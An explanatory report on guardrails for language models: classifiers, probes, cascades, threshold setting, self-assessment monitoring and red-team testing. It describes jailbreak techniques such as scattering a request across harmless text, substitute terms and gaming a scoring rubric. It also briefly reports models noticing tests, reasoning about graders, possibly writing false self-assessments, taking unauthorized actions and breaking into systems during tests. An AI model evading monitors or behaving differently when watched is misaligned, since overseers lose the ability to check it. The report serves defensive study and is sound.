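A better argument for developers to add a guardrail starts with the possibility that the model and the guardrail make different mistakes. This argument holds even if developers have access to the model and can afford to retrain it without making it forget earlier training. An attacker has to find a text that gets the model to help and also gets past the guardrail, usually without seeing the guardrail's weights. Jain and colleagues note that commercial systems such as Apple's Face ID already get much of their security from keeping their models secret. Secrecy can't fully protect a guardrail, because attackers can learn from repeated attempts.

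Updating a guardrail separately from the model also limits the damage from a bad fix. When Anthropic retrained its classifier on new attacks, false positives on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. This would inconvenience biologists, but it wouldn't make Claude worse at mathematics or French. Changing the model's own weights could affect its performance in any of these subjects.

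A developer can also adjust how strict a guardrail is without retraining, by changing the score at which it blocks. For the classifiers it deployed in 2025, Anthropic aimed for fewer false positives than in the version red-teamers had attacked, and accepted that the classifiers might be less robust. It could later reverse this tradeoff, or apply it to only one subject. The model's own tendency to refuse is much harder to adjust this precisely.

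Finally, guardrails let a developer apply different rules to different customers. A security company may need to find the same software flaws that a criminal wants to exploit. If the developer removed this ability through training, the security company would lose it too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how Anthropic avoided this by putting fewer safeguards on Mythos 5 than on Fable 5. When the US restrictions ended, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for US organizations that the federal government had approved.

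Exemptions create a risk, because an attacker might pose as a trusted customer or steal a customer's access key. For its 2025 exemptions from the weapons classifiers, Anthropic examined whether an organization was legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security. A developer could instead train a separate model for each group, which multiplies the testing, or state the rules in a system prompt, which relies on the model to follow instructions under attack.

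### Who agrees, and who doesn't

In June 2024, Dong and colleagues described guardrails as standard practice for deployed language models. In *AI Ethics by Design* (2024), Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu call safeguards applied during training and data processing "far from sufficient". They want organizations to write their own rules, since a hospital and a bank have different duties to their customers. All three were affiliated with the company Preamble, which may have had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

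The developers' own statements carry more weight, because they could choose to rely on training alone. Google presents the adversarial training of Gemini as a complement to outside defences. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that anyone could find effective universal jailbreaks for most AI models that relied on refusals alone. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that people could use the model to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra with guardrails as well as training.

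Most of the disagreement concerns how much guardrails can achieve. Dong and colleagues fear an endless cycle of attacks and defences, and want guardrails with mathematical guarantees. They also write that guardrails should handle specific, well-defined situations and can't resolve every conflict between requirements. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre goes further and advises concentrating on limiting the harm from successful attacks instead of trying to prevent them all, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*. For example, no prompt can make an assistant send money if it lacks the ability to do so. This advice challenges reliance on guardrails as much as reliance on training.

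### Questions before relying on training alone

Training alone may be enough for a model that can do little harm and has no access to other systems. A developer should be able to answer these questions before deciding that its model is in this category:

- **How much help would an attacker need?** Anthropic designed its weapons safeguards for attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledges that they protect less well against someone who needs only a few answers, so a low attack success rate may still be too high.
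- **Has anyone tested the model against people who can adapt their attacks?** Refusing a fixed list of harmful requests doesn't answer this.
- **How would we learn about a new jailbreak, and how many days would pass before every user had a fixed model?** The count should include retraining, testing and release.
- **What else did the last safety update change?** Tests should cover other languages, long conversations and the use of tools, as well as general knowledge.
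- **Do some customers have a legitimate need for the help we want to refuse to others?** If so, training one model to refuse everybody won't work.

A deployer starts with less control and less information, so it needs different answers:

- **Which checks does the developer run on the service we use, and which can we change?** Two interfaces to the same model may have different guardrails.
- **Which of our rules does the developer know nothing about?** General safety training won't teach a model the supermarket's refund policy.
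- **What could the assistant do if a customer got around the system prompt?** A wrong answer about opening hours is a nuisance, but an assistant that can issue refunds or look up addresses could cause a serious loss. The supermarket could remove these powers or require an employee's approval.
- **How will we notice when the developer changes the model or its filters?** The supermarket should keep a set of test questions and run it regularly.
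- **What will protect us if we have to switch models?** Fable 5's customers lost access on the day of the government's order. A replacement model will have had different safety training, but a deployer that runs its own guardrail can keep using it.

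## Building a guardrail and setting its threshold

A deployer building its own guardrail can start with free software. In 2024, Dong and colleagues ran three open-source tools: Llama Guard, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. They concluded that the tools provided basic infrastructure but little guidance on turning it into a satisfactory guardrail.

### Three open tools and their successors

Llama Guard is a version of Llama 2 that Meta fine-tuned to classify conversations. It takes a conversation and a list of categories as input and predicts which categories apply. A deployer can adapt it by rewriting the list, but the result then depends on how well the model interprets the new categories.

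NeMo Guardrails, from the chip company NVIDIA, is a program that runs between the user and the model. The deployer writes sample messages and specifies in Colang, a small programming language, how the conversation should continue after each one. The program converts every incoming message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the samples with the most similar numbers and follows the instructions for those samples. A supermarket could write a few sample requests for medical advice and have the assistant refer all similar messages to a pharmacist. A request worded unlike any of the samples might trigger the wrong instructions.

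Guardrails AI mainly checks the form of an answer. The deployer specifies what an answer must look like, for example that a price must be a number, and can add classifiers for problems such as toxicity. If an answer fails, the program generates a corrective prompt for the model and checks the new answer.

Developers have since released many more classifiers. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists the details of several.

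| Classifier | Built on | Weights | Year | Training examples | Accepts the deployer's own categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2023 | 13,997 | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 | 12 billion | 2025 | Not given | No |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2025 | 514,617 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 2025 | Not given | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | 0.6 to 8 billion | 2025 | 1.19 million | No |
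| YuFeng-XGuard | Qwen3 | 0.6 or 8 billion | 2026 | 2.8 million | Yes |

The last column conflicts with Dong and colleagues' description of Llama Guard. The two sources may be using different standards, since a model can accept a new list of categories without having learned to apply it reliably. A supermarket with unusual rules should test how reliably a classifier applies them before choosing one.

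NVIDIA made its Aegis classifier by fine-tuning Llama Guard on 13 categories of risk (*Opir*, 2026), and later built Nemotron Safety Guard on Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* describes a smaller classifier, fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 3, that can reason before it gives a verdict. NVIDIA also suggests training it to keep a customer service assistant on topic. NeMo Guardrails is still in development, and each of its checks can now allow, block or transform a text, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

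The company behind Guardrails AI also publishes a ranking of 24 guardrails, in which its own products lead most categories. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is an independent comparison of 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialized classifiers, and others were general models, such as GPT-5.4, instructed to judge the text. The best systems of both kinds caught 93% to 96% of harmful content with similarly few false positives, and the specialized ones typically took about a fifth of the time. General models were usually better at spotting jailbreaks, though the closed-source ones cost 10 to 100 times as much. The content tests left out borderline cases, so the systems will probably make more errors on real traffic.

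### Writing down what to forbid and what to permit

Anthropic builds guardrails for its own models, and other companies can't install them around theirs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which was meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like Constitutional AI, the method starts from written rules, but it uses them to train a separate classifier and leaves the assistant unchanged.

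The rules list both harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and producing them in larger amounts. The harmless list includes naming common medications, teaching school chemistry and explaining the properties of household chemicals. The rules therefore permit questions such as "Which cleaning products should I never mix?"

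Sharma and colleagues say the harmless list is essential for avoiding needless refusals. Without it, most of the chemistry in the training data would be dangerous, and the classifier could learn to flag chemistry itself, much as early toxicity filters learned to flag the word "gay".

### Producing the training examples

A model writes most of the training examples. Anthropic uses one it trained to be helpful but not harmless, because an ordinary assistant would refuse to write harmful examples. This model writes requests covering every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.

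These examples are too tidy to train a classifier to recognize real attacks, so Anthropic translates and paraphrases them, changes the system prompts and wraps the requests in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. It also has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of jailbreaking techniques, including long attacks and attacks spread over several messages. To reduce false positives, it adds a large collection of harmless text from contractors and doesn't use its customers' conversations for this purpose.

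The developer can quickly repeat these steps for a new danger, but the examples are limited to what the generating model can produce and the attacks the researchers thought of.

### Checking an answer as the model writes it

The first system uses one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer. Chat assistants normally display an answer while they are still writing it, so a check at the end would come too late. The output classifier therefore scores the answer after every token, and the service stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold.

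The training data labels only complete answers as harmful or harmless, so the classifier has to learn to predict that label from the beginning of an answer. Anthropic trains it with this loss:

$$L(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\, L_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After the first $T'$ tokens, the classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the whole answer will be harmful. $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is $-\log p$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so it is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong. $L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, which preserves the classifier's ability to model language, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

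Suppose 2% of the training answers that begin "When you mix these two products" turn out to be harmful. The best estimate after those words is 2%, which is too low to stop the answer. If the answer continues with quantities for filling a room, the estimate rises and the service stops the answer. In another version of the loss, $p$ is the highest estimate so far. This matches how the service works, since it can't resume an answer it has stopped, and the researchers found that this version improved performance.

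An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused far too many requests. The improved version refused an additional 0.38% of claude.ai traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Every request requires this extra computation, including those that have nothing to do with chemistry.

### Reading the question and the answer together

A classifier that reads only one side of a conversation can miss harm that depends on both. Anthropic's later testing found attacks that exploited this. Some scattered a request across a longer, harmless-looking text that the input classifier let through. Others had the model answer in substitute terms that looked innocent without the question.

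In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks each new part of the answer in the context of the whole conversation. Anthropic could use its existing input classifier for this without special training. Per attempt, red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often as with the old pair, but the new classifier used 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read every answer.

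Deployers also have to choose where to place a guardrail. *FreoStream* (2026) compares open classifiers that check only the prompt, the prompt and the finished answer, or each token as it appears. The supermarket could check only prompts to save money, or hold back each answer until a classifier has checked all of it. Its answers are short, so customers might accept the delay. The delay would be a bigger problem for a programming assistant that works for several minutes.

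### A probe inside the model

Every classifier described so far has to process the conversation from the beginning, although the assistant has already done so. A linear probe avoids the repetition by reading the assistant's internal computations. *PGuard* (2026) calls guardrails of this type native and separate safety models external. After token $t$, the probe computes

$$p_t = \sigma\big(W^\top \psi_t + b\big)$$

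$\psi_t$ is a long list of numbers taken from all layers of the assistant's network. Training sets the weights $W$, one for each number, and the constant $b$. The weighted sum, $z_t = W^\top\psi_t + b$, is called a logit, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability.

For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

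A simple probe of this kind raises too many false alarms, so Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to its training. They first average the logit over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one odd word has a logit of 12 and the 15 tokens before it each have a logit of −4. The word's logit alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average of all 16 logits is −3, which gives a probability of about 5%.

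They also weight the loss towards the tokens that look most harmful. The weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 1$. This deals with a problem in the labels. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one becomes harmful, an ordinary loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening. With these weights, a passage with an average logit of −4 counts about 3,000 times less than one with a logit of 4. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. In a harmless answer, any passage that the probe confidently calls harmful dominates the loss, which discourages false positives.

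On a fixed set of red-teaming conversations, the probe almost matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. It also works only with the model whose computations it was trained on, so the developer needs a new probe for each model, and a deployer without access to those computations can't build one.

The probe and the external classifier worked better together than either did alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data. This supports combining two different safeguards.

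### What a cascade saves

In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a better one. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads only to a second check. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$ and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

The first stage of Anthropic's first cascade was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and sent it about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's compute is $c_2 = 1$, the average was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so improving the second stage would have saved little. The researchers instead replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute and sent only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. This lowered the average to about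 0.055, an eighth of what it had been.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score combines both logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The researchers ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
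| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. If the old pair used as much compute as the system in the 2025 paper, which added 23.7%, the final system adds less than 1%. It is less clear how much it reduces needless refusals. Anthropic compares its rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but a later version of the old design flagged only 0.073%, and two of the systems that use more compute flagged less than the final system.

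If the probe in a cascade gives a harmful exchange a low score, the second classifier never reads it, so improving that classifier can't fix the miss. OpenAI limits this risk differently in a two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The first stage detects only whether a conversation concerns biology. This is easier than detecting an attack, but it sends many ordinary biology questions to the second stage.

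### Choosing the threshold

To set a classifier's threshold, developers usually run it on a large collection of harmless conversations and pick the score that only a small share of them exceed. Cunningham and colleagues mostly used a share of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, but the rates on Anthropic's own traffic were lower, as the table shows. A deployer should therefore set the threshold on conversations that are like its own customers' and are not in the training data.

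Measuring rates this low requires a lot of data. Among 10,000 harmless conversations, a true rate of 0.05% produces five flags on average, and chance could easily make it three or seven. With 200,000 conversations, the expected number is 100, and it usually varies by only about 10.

Some classifiers offer a cruder choice. Qwen3Guard labels a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and in its strict mode controversial texts count as unsafe.

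### Why most flags are wrong

Most of a guardrail's flags can be wrong even when it is very accurate, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It then flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

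In general, if a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the guardrail catches a share $d$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Changing the threshold changes $d$ and $f$ together. The first and last rows below use invented rates.

| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
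|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| High | 80% | 0.005% | 80 | 500 | 14% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low catches four more harmful exchanges but adds 45,000 false flags. A developer might accept that when screening for weapons that could kill thousands of people, but not for rude language. The choice also depends on who uses the service, because that affects how many exchanges are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 were harmful, about 66% of the flags at the middle threshold would be correct.

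Whether 5,000 false flags are too many depends on what the service does in response. If it withholds the answer, one harmless exchange in 2,000 fails. Most users would never notice, though biologists would notice more often than others. If the service closed accounts after a single flag, more than 98% of the closures would be wrong.

### Base rates in a cascade

A first stage makes the second stage's task easier by removing most of the harmless traffic. Suppose a probe passes on 5.5% of the 10 million exchanges, or 550,000, including 97 of the 100 harmful ones. About 1 in 5,700 of these is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 before. The second classifier can now flag 0.9% of the harmless exchanges it receives, instead of 0.05%, and still produce the same 5,000 false flags. In practice the advantage is smaller, because the harmless exchanges that the probe passes on are also the ones that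 look most dangerous.

The cascade has saved computing power so far, but its flags are no more accurate. A third check by a stronger model can improve their accuracy. If that model reviews the 5,095 flagged exchanges, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the others, 90 correct flags and 50 false ones remain, so about 64% are correct. The third check also discards five harmful exchanges that the earlier stages had caught.

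Anthropic faced an even lower base rate in 2026, when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The search confirmed four incidents that the company already knew about and found no others as serious. If the second stage had wrongly flagged even 0.01% of the transcripts it reviewed, those four would have been mixed in with 920 false alarms.

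### What happens after a flag

The simplest response is to stop the answer, and this must happen immediately. During the red-teaming of Anthropic's first classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

Milder responses suit less certain cases. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic sends many blocked cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model, so the user still gets some help. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation when a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. These instructions help only to the extent that the model follows them.

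A service can also give worse help without telling the user. A forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, criticizes Anthropic for a safeguard that limits how well Claude helps with building frontier language models. The post argues that nobody can draw a clear line between this work and other AI research, including safety research. Keeping a safeguard secret gives attackers less information, but it also prevents researchers from noticing and reporting false positives.

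The builder also has to decide what happens if the guardrail stops working. A system that "fails open" lets the text through, and one that "fails closed" blocks it. In version 0.24 of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA made checks on streamed answers fail closed. The same version fixed a fault that counted a classifier's unreadable response as a pass. Failing open for an hour may be acceptable for the supermarket's assistant, but a service that could help with weapons has more reason to fail closed.

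A guardrail also has to run on every route to the model, because even a good classifier detects nothing on a route where it is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's own contractors used its models without this protection.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Some flags only send a conversation for later review. In October 2026, Anthropic announced such a system, which it had been running since June. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each answer, the service adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see the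 instruction or the assessment.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can also be wrong.

The method takes little extra computation because the service still has its computations from the conversation in memory, so Claude doesn't have to read the conversation again. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the additional computation at under 2%. According to the report, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first wrote sample assessments based on the full safety rules. Anthropic then fine-tuned Claude to predict these, calculating the loss only on the assessments so that the training wouldn't teach Claude to imitate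 the harmful messages. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded assessments with the correct format, category and priority.

Larger models caught far more violations. Of the four sizes tested, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96%, again with 1% false positives. Claude also recognized most cases of fraud when the researchers had left fraud out of the training examples. An ordinary classifier trained on a fixed list of categories would be more likely to miss those cases.

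A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking, because it would produce 100,000 false flags in the example with 10 million exchanges. Blocking would also let attackers see which messages had triggered a flag. In Anthropic's tests, blocking lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. The company therefore collects the flags in the background, groups them by customer every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team.

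Grouping conversations by customer makes a weak signal much stronger. Suppose a customer has 20 harmless conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 1,000. A customer with 20 harmful conversations and a 78% chance of a flag on each would almost certainly reach three. But false flags aren't independent when a toxicologist asks similar questions all day, so a person still has to look at the account. According to 凤凰网, this process uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

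Self-assessment has features of both training-time methods and guardrails. Anthropic trains the ability into the same weights that produce the answers. But the assessment doesn't change the answer, and the service acts on it from outside, as it would on a guardrail's flag. A probe is closer to an ordinary guardrail because its weights are separate from the assistant's, even though it reads the assistant's computations.

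The case for a second safeguard depends on it making different mistakes from the first. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that small moderation models can't reason well enough to understand a complicated conversation, but a prompt that has jailbroken the assistant hasn't also jailbroken them. Self-assessment can understand the conversation, but it relies on a short instruction to undo a jailbreak that may have worked on the same weights a moment earlier. O’Shei expects companies to combine it with fixed controls that the model can't override.

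The objection is weaker for users who openly ask for harmful things, and Zhang and colleagues report that the method has found large-scale misuse that the company's other methods missed. The objection is stronger when the model itself misbehaves, because a model willing to deceive its user could also write a false assessment. Even so, self-assessment has recorded cases in which Claude took actions that the user hadn't authorized.

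## Testing the same model with and without guardrails

A guardrail costs money and sometimes blocks harmless work, so its developer needs to know how much protection it adds beyond the model's safety training. The simplest test is to run the same model with the guardrail on and off. Many published comparisons are harder to interpret because the model, the attackers or the questions changed along with the guardrail.

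### What a fair test needs

To test a guardrail that blocks help with making poisonous gas, a developer should run the same model with and without it, using the same weights, system prompt and settings. If the guarded run uses a newer model, better training may explain part of the improvement. Both runs should also include harmless requests, because a guardrail that blocked everything would stop every attack. This gives four measurements, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests in each run.

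| | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | Attacks that training fails to stop | Attacks that training and the guardrail both fail to stop |
| Harmless requests | Over-refusals | Over-refusals and false positives |

The hostile requests should come from people or programs that can change a failed attempt and try again. Developers train guardrails on known jailbreaks, so replaying those mainly tests whether the guardrail has learned them. Adaptive attackers are a harder and more realistic test. They should also work on each version separately, since a prompt refined against the guarded model isn't necessarily the best attack on the unguarded one.

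Somebody then has to decide which attacks succeeded. If a program does this, the developer has to check its verdicts against human judgement.

### What no failures in 3,000 attempts means

Suppose 3,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail. If each attack has a probability $p$ of success, the probability that $n$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

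$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 3,000 test attacks fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 0.1%. A guardrail that let through one attack in 1,000 would still produce this result about 5% of the time. At that rate, if a service received a million similar attacks, about 1,000 could succeed. If only 100 attacks are tested and all fail, the limit is 3%.

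The limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source as those in the test, not to an attacker who learns from each failure. A lock with six numbered dials has a million combinations, so 3,000 random guesses would open it only 0.3% of the time, and a test that used them would correctly put the success rate per guess below 0.1%. But if each dial clicks at the right number, the lock is useless, because a thief needs at most 60 tries. A guardrail that shows users when it has blocked them gives attackers similar feedback.

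The number of hours or attempts that adaptive attackers need to succeed is more informative than their success rate. That number depends on who takes part, what tools they have and how much they can earn.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Tests can produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have a model judge them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human verdicts on two sets of answers to jailbreak prompts. Five of the judges ran on the same underlying model, which made their methods easier to compare. The best was JADES, which splits the forbidden question into parts and scores the answer to each. It counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set as successes, and 3.9% in the other.

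A judge from the JailbreakBench test collection gives a single overall verdict, and it did much worse. In the harder set, which left out refusals, people judged 73 of the 330 answers to be successful attacks. Mu's reported error rates imply that this judge counted about 85 successes, of which only 55 were real, and missed 18. Its accuracy was still 85.5% because most of the attacks had failed.

Such errors matter most when a guardrail works well. If a judge recognizes a share $s$ of the real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures, a true attack success rate $a$ appears as

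$$m = s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

The table uses the results for JADES on the harder set, where $f$ was 3.9% and $s$ works out at about 92%.

| True attack success rate | Measured rate | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 80% | 99% |
| 14% | 16% | 79% |
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 11% |

With this judge, a guardrail that cut attack success from 14% to 0.5%, a factor of 28, would appear to cut it by a factor of only about four. A tester can avoid much of the problem by automatically counting blocked answers as failed attacks and having a person read every reported success.

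The exact error rates won't carry over to other tests. Both sets are in English, and each comes from a team that also proposed one of the six judges. The JADES team made one of the sets, but its method also did best on the other set.

Attackers can target the judge too. When Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, a rubric awarded points for each relevant detail in an answer. The highest-scoring participants mostly exploited this rubric instead of defeating the classifiers. Some got the model to write very long answers, which collected points simply by being long.

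### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model reasoned about graders during training more than earlier models did, and more often remarked during tests that it might be under evaluation. The model didn't always put this awareness into words, so the researchers also looked for it in the model's internal computations.

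Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have undermined its overall conclusions about the model's behaviour. Internal pilot use had revealed no frequent worrying behaviour and no new kinds of it. Some tests also used real company code, and the model seemed to have difficulty distinguishing these from ordinary work. The company expects the problem to become more important with future models.

In a guardrail test, this awareness can make the model's training look better than it is. Suppose a model would give harmful help in 10% of real attacks but in only 2% of attacks it recognizes as tests. The tester would underestimate how much the guardrail has to catch. The guardrail would also receive only a fifth as many harmful answers, so there would be less evidence about how many it misses. Testing the model with and without the guardrail in the same setting makes the comparison fairer but doesn't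 correct the rate of harmful answers measured for either version.

### The first classifiers against training alone

Sharma and colleagues used two tests to measure how much their classifiers added to safety training. In the first, they replayed a random tenth of the prompts that paid participants had written on several versions of the system. They counted an attack as a success if the answer contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safety training.

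| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and a classifier on inputs | 2% |
| Safety training and classifiers on inputs and outputs | 0.5% |

Because the prompts stayed the same, the table shows what each layer adds against them. The participants had written these prompts for a system with both safety training and classifiers, so plain harmful requests, which training stops best, were probably rare. The table therefore doesn't show that safety training is nearly worthless. The participants had also often changed the meaning of a question to get it through, which the researchers suggest is why even the model without safety training seldom gave harmful answers.

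The second test used improved classifiers for chemical weapons and a large set of automatically generated attacks, including kinds that were not in the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the attacks with safety training alone, and to fewer than 5% with the classifiers added.

Without guardrails, 14% of the attacks succeeded in the first test and 86% in the second. The rates differ mainly because the researchers chose the attacks differently. For the second test, they kept only prompts that had worked on a model without safety training, and they required less detail for an attack to count as a success. Neither rate estimates how often a typical attacker would succeed, so the drop from adding guardrails within each test is more informative than the starting rate.

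The additional refusal rate of 0.38% comes from running this second system on 5,000 ordinary conversations. That is only about 19 refusals, so the true increase could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

This second test met most of the conditions for a fair comparison, but it had no human attackers who could adapt. The paid participants in the first test could adapt, but they attacked a prototype that no company could sell because it refused about 44% of claude.ai traffic. Neither experiment therefore shows how well a usable version would have withstood determined human attackers.

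Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None of the jailbreaks they reported got the model to answer all ten questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model, the best participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

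The researchers used this participant to estimate the risk from a project with many steps. If a project needed ten detailed answers and each had an independent 60% chance of success, an attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But real attackers can retry, and the questions differed in difficulty. Participants answered the easiest in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four. An attacker who needed only the easy answers would succeed far more often than this estimate.

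### How long a universal jailbreak takes

Anthropic later opened a similar challenge to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its 2025 report on its weapons safeguards says that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four took 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. After answering seven questions, each needed at least three more hours for the last.

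A real attacker would have had less help than the participants, who learned from the rubric whether their answers were good enough. Without that feedback, someone with little scientific training might not notice that an answer was wrong. The participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question.

Their jailbreaks also produced worse answers than a model without safety training or classifiers did. Across the eight questions, the successful answers averaged 4.8 points on the rubric, compared with 7.0 for the unguarded model, partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

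The classifiers that Anthropic deployed used smaller models than the ones in this challenge, so they might have been easier to defeat. To check, Anthropic replayed attacks from its earlier bounty programme that had drawn out substantial detail. The new version blocked 98.3% of them and the old one 93.1%. This is reassuring only about old attacks, because nobody had adapted them to the new version.

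Cunningham and colleagues compared three later versions of the guardrail by how often red-teamers found a serious weakness. They defined a serious weakness as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Guardrail | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
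| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The difference between the first two rows rests on little evidence. If both guardrails were equally weak and attempts were independent, red-teamers would still find two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time, because they attacked it less. The jailbreak times also favor the exchange classifier, but there are even fewer of them. Four jailbreaks got the model to answer every question under the old pair, after 27 hours on average. Only one did so under the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

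The underlying model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old pair to Claude Opus 4 for the other two. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the system's resistance to attack depends mostly on the classifier. The questions and rewards changed again for the cascade.

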